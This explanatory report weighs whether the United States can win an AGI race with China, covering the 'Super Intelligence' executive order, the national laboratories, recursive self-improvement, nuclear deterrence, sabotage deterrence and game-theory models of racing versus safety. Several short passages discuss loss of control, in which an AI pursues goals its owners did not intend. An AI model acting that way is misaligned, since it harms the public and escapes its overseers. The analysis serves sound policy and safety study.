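# Can the United States win a race to AGI, and what should its government and national laboratories do?

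## What is meant by the race, by winning and by the national labs

The United States and China build most of the world's leading AI systems, and since January 2025 the US government has treated their competition as a race the United States must win. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google develop these systems. The Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories, several of which grew out of the wartime atomic bomb project, contribute supercomputers, scientific instruments and classified knowledge. Since November 2025 they have also carried out the Genesis Mission, a federal program to speed up science with AI. The meaning of winning is much less clear. American officials have used the word both for having the most powerful AI and for selling American chips to foreign governments, and a policy that serves one aim can damage the other.

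### AGI, frontier AI and "Super Intelligence"

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. No official definition exists, and writers use different ones. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, a news report on the government's new name for AI, equates AGI with human-equivalent AI. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, by Colin Kahl, a former US under secretary of defense, and Jim Mitre of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, defines it as a hypothetical AI "that could outthink the smartest humans". A system with the skills of a competent accountant, programmer and paralegal might meet Business Today's definition but not Kahl and Mitre's. Two countries using different definitions could therefore each claim correctly to have won the race.

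Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so the systems that count as frontier change every few months. A model is the trained program at the core of an AI product. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, a US executive order of June 2026 directs the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a secret benchmark for identifying frontier models. One of the two agencies, the National Security Agency, will use it to decide which new models qualify. Companies that take part in the scheme, which is voluntary, can ask whether a model still in development is likely to qualify.

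Superintelligence has long meant an AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field, which is further off than AGI. On September 29, 2026, the word gained a second, much wider meaning in federal documents when President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, which requires executive agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI". Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, described the change as an attempt to rebrand AI with an existing term of art.

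The order defines "Super Intelligence" as exactly the technologies that the US Code already calls artificial intelligence, although its preamble praises systems that have outgrown the old name. The full text is in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* paraphrases the definition as a machine-based system that, for objectives set by humans, makes predictions, recommendations or decisions affecting real or virtual environments. That includes spam filters and the software that suggests the next film on a streaming service. A federal agency's report on American leadership in "Super Intelligence" is therefore about AI in general, and the term doesn't imply that a machine has surpassed human beings.

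Trump's own explanation was about image. A week before signing the order, he told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The legal effect is small so far. The law firm Arnold & Porter points out in *What’s In A Name?* (2026) that the order changes no statute, places no obligation on private parties and contains no penalty. Older regulations, contracts and grants keep their wording.

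One provision could matter more because it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted one, existing AI laws could cover more or fewer products. Trump has since tried to extend the name's use beyond the government, announcing after the November midterm elections that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, would soon make the term mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking and could face a free-speech challenge in court.

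Two initiatives that concern present-day AI already use the new name. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a set of voluntary commitments by six technology companies. The Super Intelligence Force is a federal task force that is to study AI risks and, according to the Hindustan Times, coordinate the government's AI strategy.

### What the United States says it wants to win

Trump ordered a national plan for AI in his first week back in office (Federal Register, 2025). The White House published it in July 2025 under the title "Winning the Race". The introduction to *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens by saying that the United States "is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". It says the country with "the largest AI ecosystem" will set the world's AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. The order that created the Genesis Mission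 four months later, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), opens in nearly the same words, describing America as "in a race for global technology dominance".

The plan's introduction compares this contest with the space race, which the United States "won". The comparison is loose, because the space race had a recognizable finish, the landing on the Moon. A contest to have the largest ecosystem has no such finish, and the country that leads one year can lose its lead the next.

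The plan goes on to set several further aims, none of which is to build the first AGI. The first of its three parts, in the copy kept by the policy archive AGORA, *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), says that America "must have the most powerful AI systems in the world" and must also lead in applying them. A few pages later, it identifies the main bottleneck as the "limited and slow adoption of AI" rather than the models themselves, especially in large, established organizations, with healthcare as a leading example. The third part concerns foreign markets. According to the government's website for *America's AI Action Plan*, the task there is to "drive adoption of American AI systems, computing hardware, and standards throughout the world".

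So at least five things can go by the name of winning, and they call for different evidence.

Building AGI first is a single event, if people can agree on when it has happened, while keeping a lead in models is an ongoing condition. Anyone can check that lead on a given day by measuring the lag, which is the time by which one country's best models trail the other's. A country could achieve one without the other. It could lead for a decade and then come second to AGI because its rival found a better method late in the race, or it could reach AGI first and have others copy the achievement within months.

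Success in diffusion, the spread of AI through the economy, can be measured by output per worker and the number of firms using the technology. Models well behind the frontier may be good enough for much of it. Military dominance depends on what armed forces can buy, secure and train their people to use, and a model doesn't contribute to it if soldiers aren't permitted to run it. Setting technical standards means that other countries build on one's own chips, software interfaces and testing rules, and find it costly to switch. Kahl and Mitre quote David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, on this last aim: "If 80 percent of the world uses the American tech stack, that's winning." (A tech stack is all the layers of an AI product, from chips and data centers up to the models.) The United States could meet Sacks's test even with models a year out of date.

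### Five races, and how a country can win one and lose another

Kahl and Mitre divide the contest similarly, but they treat the sprint to AGI and the lead in models as one race and add a race that both countries should avoid. In 2025, they wrote that the United States had a narrow lead in the first race and that its position in the other four was "far more precarious".

| Race | United States | China |
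|---|---|---|
| To innovate, up to AGI | Ahead, partly because of controls on chip exports | Best models only months behind; gains from its own research and from theft |
| To bring AI into defense and intelligence | Slow purchasing; agencies lack early access to the newest models | Direct state-imposed link between civilian and military technology |
| To bring AI into the economy | Strong in software, behind in manufacturing | World leader in installing industrial robots; some factories run without workers |
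| To build the world's tech stack | Investment goes mainly to wealthy partner countries | Subsidized, "good enough" systems for developing countries |
| To the bottom, on safety | Tempted to cut corners | Tempted to cut corners |

This list is more useful for its structure than for its scores, which are the judgments of two experienced policy specialists in a short essay and are not equally well supported. Anyone can check the claim about robots against installation figures. The essay describes Chinese models as "months behind" without specifying which models or tests. The military comparison infers results from institutions. China's system may move civilian technology into its forces faster, but the essay gives no example of it doing so with AI.

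Suppose an American company releases the best model in the world and a Chinese company matches it eight months later. Chinese manufacturers put the Chinese model into their robots within a year, but American hospitals and factories take six years to adopt the American one because of regulation, distrust and old equipment. The United States has then won the race to innovate but lost the race for the economy, even though it never fell behind at the frontier. Kahl and Mitre warn that the country could win the race to the frontier "only to lose the broader contest".

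The aims also compete for the same resources. In May 2025 Sacks cited the need "to win the AI race" as grounds for exporting advanced AI chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, as Kahl and Mitre recall in Foreign Affairs' *The Real AI Race*. Such sales help spread the American tech stack, but they also move compute, the computing power on which new models depend, out of the country. Kahl and Mitre want both strict export controls and government-backed finance for American digital infrastructure in developing countries. An official following their advice would still have to decide which aim each chip sale should serve.

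The last race Kahl and Mitre describe is unusual because both sides would bear the losses. The disasters they have in mind are misuse by terrorists or rogue states, accidental military escalation and the loss of control over a superintelligent system. A government that hurries its companies past safety work can improve its chances in the first race but make these disasters more likely. Kahl and Mitre propose crisis exercises and narrow cooperation with China, which could start with exchanging information about AI incidents. The Action Plan also calls for safety research on why models behave as they do and how to control them, partly because the military cannot rely on systems whose behavior it cannot predict. Its first recommendations, though, are about removing regulation.

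Whether the five races are separate depends on whether the first AGI would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to override every rival. Kahl and Mitre expect capable models to become widely available, so being first may not be decisive and whoever uses the technology best will win. Someone who believes the first AGI would bring such an advantage has no reason to accept this, because the winner of the first race could then win the others later, even if its hospitals were slow to adopt the technology.

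### The national laboratories

"Lab" has two meanings in American writing about AI. Journalists use it for the companies that build frontier models, which are better called AI developers. It can also mean a national laboratory, one of 17 research institutions that belong to the US Department of Energy.

The department's Office of Science oversees ten of them, including Argonne near Chicago, Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Lawrence Berkeley in California. These labs mainly study physics, chemistry, materials, biology and computing, and publish most of their results. Los Alamos and Sandia in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design and maintain nuclear weapons under the National Nuclear Security Administration, a semi-autonomous part of the same department. Of the remaining four, Idaho specializes in nuclear power, the National Laboratory of the Rockies in renewable and other energy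 technology, the National Energy Technology Laboratory in fossil fuels, and Savannah River in nuclear materials and cleanup. The work of the science and weapons labs overlaps somewhat, since Oak Ridge also does classified work and Livermore publishes a good deal of ordinary science.

The government owns the laboratories' sites, buildings and equipment, but contractors run 16 of the 17 and employ their staff. Federal employees run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. A company set up by the University of Chicago operates Argonne, a subsidiary of the manufacturer Honeywell operates Sandia, and a partnership of two university systems and the nonprofit Battelle operates Los Alamos. The department sets the mission, pays most of the costs, grades each contractor every year and can eventually give the contract to someone else. The arrangement dates from the Second World War, when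 the army wanted academic scientists to work for it without becoming civil servants. It still gives the laboratories more freedom over hiring and pay than a government office has, though they cannot match what AI developers offer.

The laboratories have lawful access to secrets that the developers lack. US law treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment of its creation, so a developer without cleared staff has no legal way to check whether its model has answered a bomb-making question correctly. The laboratories also run instruments that few companies would build, such as X-ray and neutron sources for studying materials and, at Livermore, a laser that fuses hydrogen. Their decades of experiments have produced scientific data that are not available on the internet. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unveils the Genesis Mission* (2025) said the program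 would draw on those data and the laboratories' supercomputers.

The laboratories' supercomputers were designed for simulations, such as those of exploding warheads or the climate, which need very precise arithmetic. AI training can use much less precise arithmetic but needs far more chips. No national laboratory has trained a frontier model. The companies have those models, most of the engineers who know how to build them, and investors who supply far more capital than Congress has ever given the laboratories. The Action Plan accepts this division of labor. It calls for "private-sector-led innovation" and gives the Energy Department supporting jobs: automated laboratories, secure computing for restricted data, and sites for testing AI systems. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China had instead called for a government-backed "Manhattan Project" to reach AGI.

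### Dates, 2017 to 2026

In July 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China, and in November OpenAI released ChatGPT. President Biden signed an order on AI safety on October 30, 2023, and Trump rescinded it in January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*). The White House published the Action Plan in July 2025 and launched the Genesis Mission in November. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, on frontier models. On September 29 he signed the order renaming AI "Super Intelligence", and technology executives signed their accord the same day (Compton 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, led by Jay Clayton, the director of national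 intelligence (Carter 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The 60-day deadline for drafting a legal definition of "Super Intelligence" passed on November 28, 2026.

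## The argument that the first country to build AGI gains lasting dominance

The case for doing almost anything to win a race to AGI has four steps. First, AGI takes over the work of AI research. Second, the country that has it pulls further ahead of its rivals. Third, that country turns its lead into economic and military power. Fourth, it does so before anyone else can catch up or intervene. If all four steps hold, the first country to build AGI gets a decisive strategic advantage, and the slower contests over factories, armies and technical standards hardly matter. Otherwise, being first is about as valuable as a lead in any other important technology.

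This argument is weaker than it seems, because every step has to hold. Someone who gives each of the four steps a 70 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the conclusion only about 24 percent. That is still a high chance for an event this consequential, so a person can doubt every step and still take the argument seriously.

### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*. He imagines billions of automated scientists, each smarter than the best human ones, compressing a century of military development into less than a decade. In this scenario, a country one to three years ahead would outclass its rivals as thoroughly as the American-led coalition outclassed Iraq in 1991. If AI improves fast enough, he writes, "a lead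 of mere months could be decisive". He also wants a wide lead for safety, so that the leading country could pause for six months to check that it controls its systems, which would be possible with a two-year lead but not a two-month one.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expressed this fear in a September 2026 essay whose main purpose was to slow AI development. He wrote that Chinese projects with a lead in AI would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. The education writer Stefan Bauschard quotes the passage in *The Race to What?* (2026) and complains that Amodei asserts the danger more than he demonstrates it.

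Bill Drexel recommends a similar policy for different reasons in *Promethean Rivalry*, a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. He expects AI to change war more fundamentally than nuclear weapons did, because armed forces can use it for everything from logistics to autonomous weapons, while nuclear weapons serve mainly to deter. He wants the United States to seek "decisive technical superiority" because near-equal capabilities would probably start a race to the bottom in norms on issues such as human genetic engineering (CNAS, 2025). This argument for a large lead would hold even if AGI never arrived. Only Aschenbrenner explains in any detail how being first would lead to lasting dominance.

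### Whether AGI would automate AI research

The evidence for the first step has grown quickly. In Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark tracks how long a person would need to do the tasks that AI systems can complete: about 30 seconds in 2022, 40 minutes in 2024 and 12 hours in 2026. He points out that much of an AI researcher's work breaks down into tasks of a few hours.

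*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a paper by nine economists (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), contains more direct evidence about recursive self-improvement, the usual name for AI that speeds up its own development. Anthropic found that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its 2025 models. On problems with a clear score to improve, AI systems now generally beat people who are given 8 to 40 hours, but they often fail at complex debugging. Most of these figures come from the companies that sell the models.

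Even complete automation of AI research wouldn't guarantee runaway progress. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. But if each improvement is harder to find than the last, progress could slow even with a million automated researchers working day and night. *Lossy self-improvement*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, predicts that repetition and waste will grow as developers add more AI agents and compute, so that progress looks closer to a straight line than to an explosion. This prediction is based on a general view of how complex systems behave and needs to be tested with measurements.

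### When a lead grows

Suppose the follower is always four months behind the leader and capability doubles every four months. The follower will then always have half the leader's capability.

Now suppose growth is hyperbolic, which means the growth rate rises as capability rises. In the simplest case, capability is proportional to 1/(T − t), where t is the current date in months and T is the date at which the formula would give infinity. The follower has the capability the leader had four months ago, so its capability is proportional to 1/(T − t + 4). Dividing the leader's capability by the follower's gives (T − t + 4)/(T − t).

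| Months before T | Leader's multiple if capability doubles every 4 months | Leader's multiple if growth is hyperbolic |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 5 |

A year before T, the leader whose growth is hyperbolic has the smaller lead of the two, so a modest lead today is little evidence of which kind of growth is under way.

Real growth can't reach infinity, so the curve must flatten before T. If both countries face the same limit, the follower reaches it four months after the leader and the multiple falls back to 1. Hyperbolic growth therefore gives the leader a temporary advantage. For its dominance to last, the leader has to do something while it is ahead that its rival can't undo.

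The two kinds of growth differ in how strongly AI speeds up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues measure this effect by algorithmic efficiency, which rises when a developer needs less compute to train a model of a given capability. Suppose that efficiency rises by 1 percent while the number of researchers and chips stays the same. If new improvements then arrive more than 1 percent faster, progress speeds up on its own, which the economists call self-sustaining acceleration. If they arrive exactly 1 percent faster, growth is exponential. If the speedup is smaller, the growth rate falls toward zero unless people keep adding researchers and chips, as AI developers have been doing.

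According to the economists, AI progress can accelerate itself only if the product of three quantities exceeds 1: the return to research effort, the extra research effort that comes from a more capable model, and the extra capability that comes from better algorithms.

The paper puts the return to research at about 1, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. It measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Multiplying training compute by 2.7 goes with a gain of about 6.5 points, and the paper assumes that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute. Dividing 1 by 6.5 gives 0.15, so each extra point must make research about 15 percent more productive. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two successive Anthropic models.

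The economists estimate that the actual gain is 9 percent per point. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had found no clear benefit to engineers from using AI. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In a survey that Anthropic published with Mythos Preview in April 2026, its engineers reported a fourfold productivity gain from using Claude. The economists spread that gain over the 16 points, and 9 percent growth compounded 16 times is about a fourfold increase. To meet the threshold, productivity would have had to rise about ninefold over the same 16 points.

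So the feedback does not yet look strong enough, and 9 percent is probably too high for the period as a whole, since the economists think the engineers overstated their gain. But it is also an average, and the latest point is probably worth more than the earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), which shares two authors with the paper, describes the calibration as very loose and says that a rapid and extended acceleration cannot be ruled out.

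An acceleration could stall in several ways. Research may need more chips for experiments as well as more thinking, and better algorithms may help only in larger training runs. Progress could also be fast in mathematics and software, where a computer can check the answer, but slow elsewhere. That would matter a great deal in a contest between countries, because an AI that is very good at optimizing code may not be much help in building a navy.

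Cunningham and colleagues model AI development as a whole, whereas *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma 2026), models two competing economies, a leader and a follower, and asks when a temporary lead becomes permanent. The model tracks the gaps in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and their hardware. These gaps can widen because using AI produces lessons that improve it, and extra income pays for more hardware. They can narrow because rivals copy the leader and advantages fade.

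Sytsma ran thousands of simulations with widely varying assumptions. In about 20 percent of them, the two economies moved back toward parity, and that share hardly changed whether the initial head start lasted 3 months or 24. The leader's income after 20 years was at least 100 times the follower's in 39 to 62 percent of simulations, depending on the length of the head start and how fast capital could move. In 96 percent of these extreme cases, a lead in AI quality was self-reinforcing.

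Those percentages shouldn't be read as odds. Sytsma drew the strength of the self-feedback evenly from a range of −0.30 to 0.50, and that choice alone produced an intelligence explosion in more than 60 percent of the simulations. No one knows whether the range is right, and he presents the results as possible outcomes. The more solid finding is that the strength of the feedback determines whether a lasting gap forms, while the length of the head start affects how large it becomes. Even with an intelligence explosion, the hundredfold gap took about ten years on average to appear, much longer than Aschenbrenner's months.

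### How a lead in AI would become national power

In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), Jacob Stokes of CNAS assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists and asks how it would affect the balance of power between the United States and China. He names five mechanisms, some of which can reduce the power of the country that has AGI.

The most familiar advantages are faster economic growth and greater productive capacity. A bigger economy can pay for more research, weapons and foreign aid, but the size of the gain is very uncertain. In a RAND growth model covering 2025 to 2045, embracing AI agents could raise an economy's annual growth by 3.8 percentage points. After ten years, the economy would be about 45 percent larger than it would otherwise have been. Sytsma's hundredfold gap requires a difference of about 26 points every year for twenty years. An extra 3.8 points would make a country much stronger,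 but would not enable it to override a rival of similar size.

AGI could also let one country consolidate its influence over the world's information, if people in many countries came to rely on that country's AI systems for news and advice. The mechanism Aschenbrenner and Amodei have in mind is new military capabilities, from cyberattacks to swarms of drones. Large-scale misalignment, or loss of control, in which the AI pursues goals its owners did not intend, could hurt the first country to build AGI more than the second. The fifth mechanism is political. If AGI put millions of people out of work, for instance, the winning government might be too busy with unrest at home to use its advantage abroad.

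Stokes argues that none of this happens automatically. A state has to find particular valuable tasks that AGI can do more cheaply than the alternatives. Bauschard makes the same point about Amodei's drones. Even if a model scores better on a benchmark, someone still has to obtain the minerals, manufacture the parts, train the units and move the equipment to the battlefield.

Aschenbrenner bases his military case on the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the fourth-largest army in the world, yet a coalition with equipment 20 to 30 years more advanced beat it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition lost 31 tanks and Iraq lost more than 3,000. But the coalition had already built its weapons and trained its soldiers to use them, whereas a country with a new superintelligence would begin with only designs. Aschenbrenner answers that robots would build robot factories and production would soar. That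 may be right, but the argument then requires an industrial revolution, which is hard to fit into a lead of a few months. He also argues that the leading country could shut down the other side's forces by hacking, which would not require factories.

Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, and China does.

### Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

Nuclear deterrence depends on a second strike, meaning that enough of a country's weapons would survive a surprise attack to destroy the attacker's cities. No sane government would attack a country that could do this. A country with AGI could therefore be far richer and better armed than a nuclear rival and still not dare to invade it. AGI would bring full dominance only if it took away the rival's ability to retaliate.

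Aschenbrenner thinks it probably would. He argues that better sensors and analysis could find the quietest submarines and the mobile launchers on land, tiny drones could sabotage the weapons before launch, and factories could turn out thousands of interceptors for every incoming missile. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, also warns of the danger. It notes that military planners have long considered a counterforce attack, which would use nuclear weapons to cripple the enemy's nuclear forces.

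The political scientist James Fearon disagrees, expecting neither a reliable disarming strike nor a perfect defense. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND and University of Pennsylvania collection, he argues that such a strike is enormously complex and that nobody can rehearse it under real conditions. The defender also has cheap countermeasures, such as decoys, random movement, computers disconnected from any network and other ways of delivering a bomb. Fearon worries more that AGI would help small groups make biological and chemical weapons.

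Destroying every warhead in a large arsenal is hard even for a very reliable attacker. Suppose a country has 300 warheads, and an attacker can destroy each with 99 percent reliability, independently of the others. On average three would survive, and the chance that none would is only about 5 percent. To have a 90 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a reliability of about 99.97 percent per warhead. Real failures wouldn't be independent, and one flaw in the defender's command system could disable many weapons together. But the attacker would have to be sure of that flaw in advance, and would risk losing its own cities if it were wrong.

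Fearon seems to be right about any lead of months, because the defender needs only a few of its weapons to survive. His case is weaker for a lead of many years, over which a much richer country could build sensors and interceptors on a scale that no one has tried. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically infeasible. A nuclear-armed country that expected to lose its deterrent in six months would have a strong reason to act before then.

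### Whether a rival could catch up

The last step in the argument is that rivals cannot respond in time. Their most obvious response is to copy the leader, a possibility central to *The AI Race Isn't Real* (2026), by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Matthew Tokson. Knowledge about AI spreads through published papers, hired researchers and spying, and also through distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of someone else's. Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

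A company's success can help its rivals even when it keeps the method secret. OpenAI released o1, its first model to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and said little about how it worked. Competitors learned from the release that the approach worked at scale, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model of the same kind. On this evidence, a leader that speeds up may also speed up its rivals.

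An advocate of racing can reasonably reply that all these leaks came from a slower period. Near an intelligence explosion, a company could keep its best model to itself, so no one outside could distill it. Four months might also be too long a delay, as the hyperbolic example shows. Arbel and Tokson answer that returns in technology usually diminish, and that a follower will soon catch up once its own systems begin to improve themselves. They are right about the end of the process, when the leader has reached a limit. But if growth is hyperbolic, they are wrong about the middle, because the follower falls further behind in relative terms every week.

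Espionage is harder for the advocates to answer. Aschenbrenner himself expects China to be able to steal the key algorithms, or even a finished automated researcher, unless American companies become much more secure. A country that stole that system could start its own intelligence explosion within days. His argument for American dominance therefore works only if the companies can protect their models from a determined state.

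Arbel and Tokson also deny that there is a finish line. They think the only lasting way to win a military race is to disable the competitor, by conquering it, destroying its capacity for research or threatening it with annihilation, and that politicians who promise victory should say whether they mean this. Under Aschenbrenner's more humane plan, the United States would use its lead to enforce safety rules on other countries and share the peaceful benefits with those that comply, as it did with nuclear technology. But China would have to accept inspection by its main rival, and it would presumably do so only under threat.

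Dan Wang, who writes about Chinese technology, said in his annual letter for 2025 that he was skeptical that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive strategic advantage. He wrote that Chinese developers are less than years behind, so they would probably build superintelligence soon after the United States did. Unless the advantage were decisive at once, he argued, the United States would lose its monopoly, as it did with the atomic bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who quotes the letter in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, replies that being first with the bomb did matter in 1945, because the Second World War would have ended differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first. He adds that coming second or even fourth made less difference in the Cold War. The value of being first thus depends partly on whether the countries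 are already at war, and the United States and China are not.

Kahl goes further in his Foreign Affairs essay, *The Myth of the AI Race*, than he did with Mitre. Its subtitle says that neither America nor China can achieve true dominance in technology, and he objects to the idea of a contest with one finish line and one victor. Much of this fits his and Mitre's earlier argument about capable models becoming widely available. The best reply is that dominance requires only a period in which one side can do something decisive and the other can't stop it. Widely available models wouldn't prevent that if the leader kept a far stronger one in reserve. Kahl's view is more convincing as long as AI progress stays roughly exponential.

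### Whether a rival could stop the leader by sabotage

A rival that cannot catch up may still be able to wreck the leader's project. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) builds a theory of deterrence on this possibility, named Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI.

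They argue that rivals will act before any state gains sole control of a superintelligence, because they can't accept either being subjugated by that state or suffering a disaster if it loses control of the system. The rivals could begin with spying, then move to covert sabotage, such as using an insider to spoil a training run, then to open cyberattacks on data centers and their power supply, and finally to missiles. Data centers are large, fragile and hard to hide. Each state knows that the others can do this, so on this view none expects a bid for dominance to succeed, and none makes one.

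To keep such a standoff stable, the three authors recommend that governments tell each other which actions would provoke which responses, and that companies build data centers far from cities. They also want states to keep advanced chips and models away from terrorists, and to continue competing without bidding for sole control. If they are right, the fourth step of the dominance argument fails because the leader never completes its bid for sole control.

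The comparison with nuclear deterrence fails because sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, when the evidence is poorest, whereas a country can wait until it is sure a nuclear attack has happened before retaliating. Satellite photographs can reveal a missile silo but not a better algorithm, and Stokes notes that the arrival of AGI may be neither distinct nor observable. A government could easily strike too late, or strike a project that was nowhere near success.

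Sytsma modeled a follower that acts only once the leader's income reaches five times its own, using strong measures against the leader's chips, supply chains and use of AI. These measures kept the gap from reaching a hundredfold in 93 percent of cases when the leader's advantage came from ordinary investment, but in only 12 percent when an intelligence explosion was under way. Acting earlier raised the success rate during an explosion to about 25 percent. Sytsma modeled economic measures, and bombing a data center might do more, but a rival that waits for proof would probably still be too late.

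Protecting AI projects is also difficult, according to Mueller's chapter in Kreps and colleagues. A state can harden or hide its projects, threaten to retaliate, or reassure its rivals, but threats work badly against cyberattacks, sabotage and assassination because the victim may never learn who was responsible. This anonymity makes sabotage more tempting, but it may also make sabotage a poor deterrent, since a company whose training run fails for no clear reason may blame its own engineers and start again.

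Sabotage between nuclear powers could also lead to war. Arbel and Tokson fear that a country facing an imminent superweapon might decide that a preemptive strike, perhaps a nuclear one, offered better odds than waiting. The more firmly Chinese leaders believe that the first AGI will bring lasting dominance, the stronger their reason to attack before an American company builds it. American leaders would have a similar reason to act against China, and Stokes advises them to hold an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. He also wants them ready to reverse engineer or steal the technology if China builds it first, which would be pointless if the first country's advantage were permanent.

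## What game-theory models say about racing and safety

A country that expects the first AGI to bring lasting dominance has a reason to hurry, and hurrying can leave less time to check that the system does what its makers want. Game theory studies choices like this, in which each player's best move depends on what the others do. A modeler decides who the players are, what they can choose and how much they value each result, then looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player could gain by changing only its own. The models can show how dangerous AGI would have to be before a self-interested government preferred to slow down, but not how dangerous it is, because the numbers that go into them are assumptions.

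### The original race model

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that later papers use as their starting point. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's own safety level, regardless of the losers' precautions.

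A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins when e = 0, and considers a rival's safe success as bad as a disaster when e = 1.

Suppose that none of the n teams knows any team's capability, including its own. If one team lowers its safety level s by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth s × e, where e is enmity, so the team gains εse/μ. But it already had a 1/n chance of winning, and a disaster is now more likely by ε if it wins, so it also loses ε/n on average. The gain equals the loss when s = μ/(en), and teams choose full safety if that number exceeds 1. More teams and more enmity therefore reduce safety. A larger μ increases it, because skipping precautions adds little to a team's chance of winning when capabilities differ greatly.

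Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody's capability known | Only one's own known | Everyone's known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
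| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance is safest because a team that knows it is in a close race has more reason to take risks. When everyone's capability is known, the leading team sets its safety level at its lead divided by e, which is just low enough to keep the runner-up from overtaking it. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, the safety level is 0.3 and the risk of disaster is 70 percent.

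Adding teams can sometimes reduce the danger. When teams know only their own capability, and with e at 0.5 and μ at 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 percent to about 1.3 percent. Only weak teams take risks in this case, and a weak team is unlikely to beat four others.

### One game worked through

A simpler game shows when two countries would choose to be careful. Each develops AGI either carefully or fast. A fast country beats a careful one, and if both make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. A careful winner never causes a catastrophe, but a fast winner causes one with probability q. Winning without a catastrophe is worth 1, losing without one is worth b, and a catastrophe is worth 0 to both countries. The table gives a country's expected value for each pair of choices, with b set at 0.4 in the last two columns.

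| Own choice | Rival's choice | Expected value | If q = 0.1 | If q = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | (1 + b)/2 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Fast | Careful | 1 − q | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Careful | Fast | (1 − q)b | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Fast | Fast | (1 − q)(1 + b)/2 | 0.63 | 0.35 |

Against a careful rival, going fast is better than being careful only if 1 − q is greater than (1 + b)/2, or equivalently if q is below (1 − b)/2. With b = 0.4, this threshold is 0.3. Against a fast rival, going fast is always better, because it gives an even chance of winning instead of certain defeat, and the risk of catastrophe is the same either way.

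At q = 0.1, each country does better by going fast, whatever its rival does. Both therefore race and get 0.63 each, although both would have got 0.70 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both. The popular argument for racing, that everyone would like to stop but nobody can risk it, has this form according to *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post that disputes the argument.

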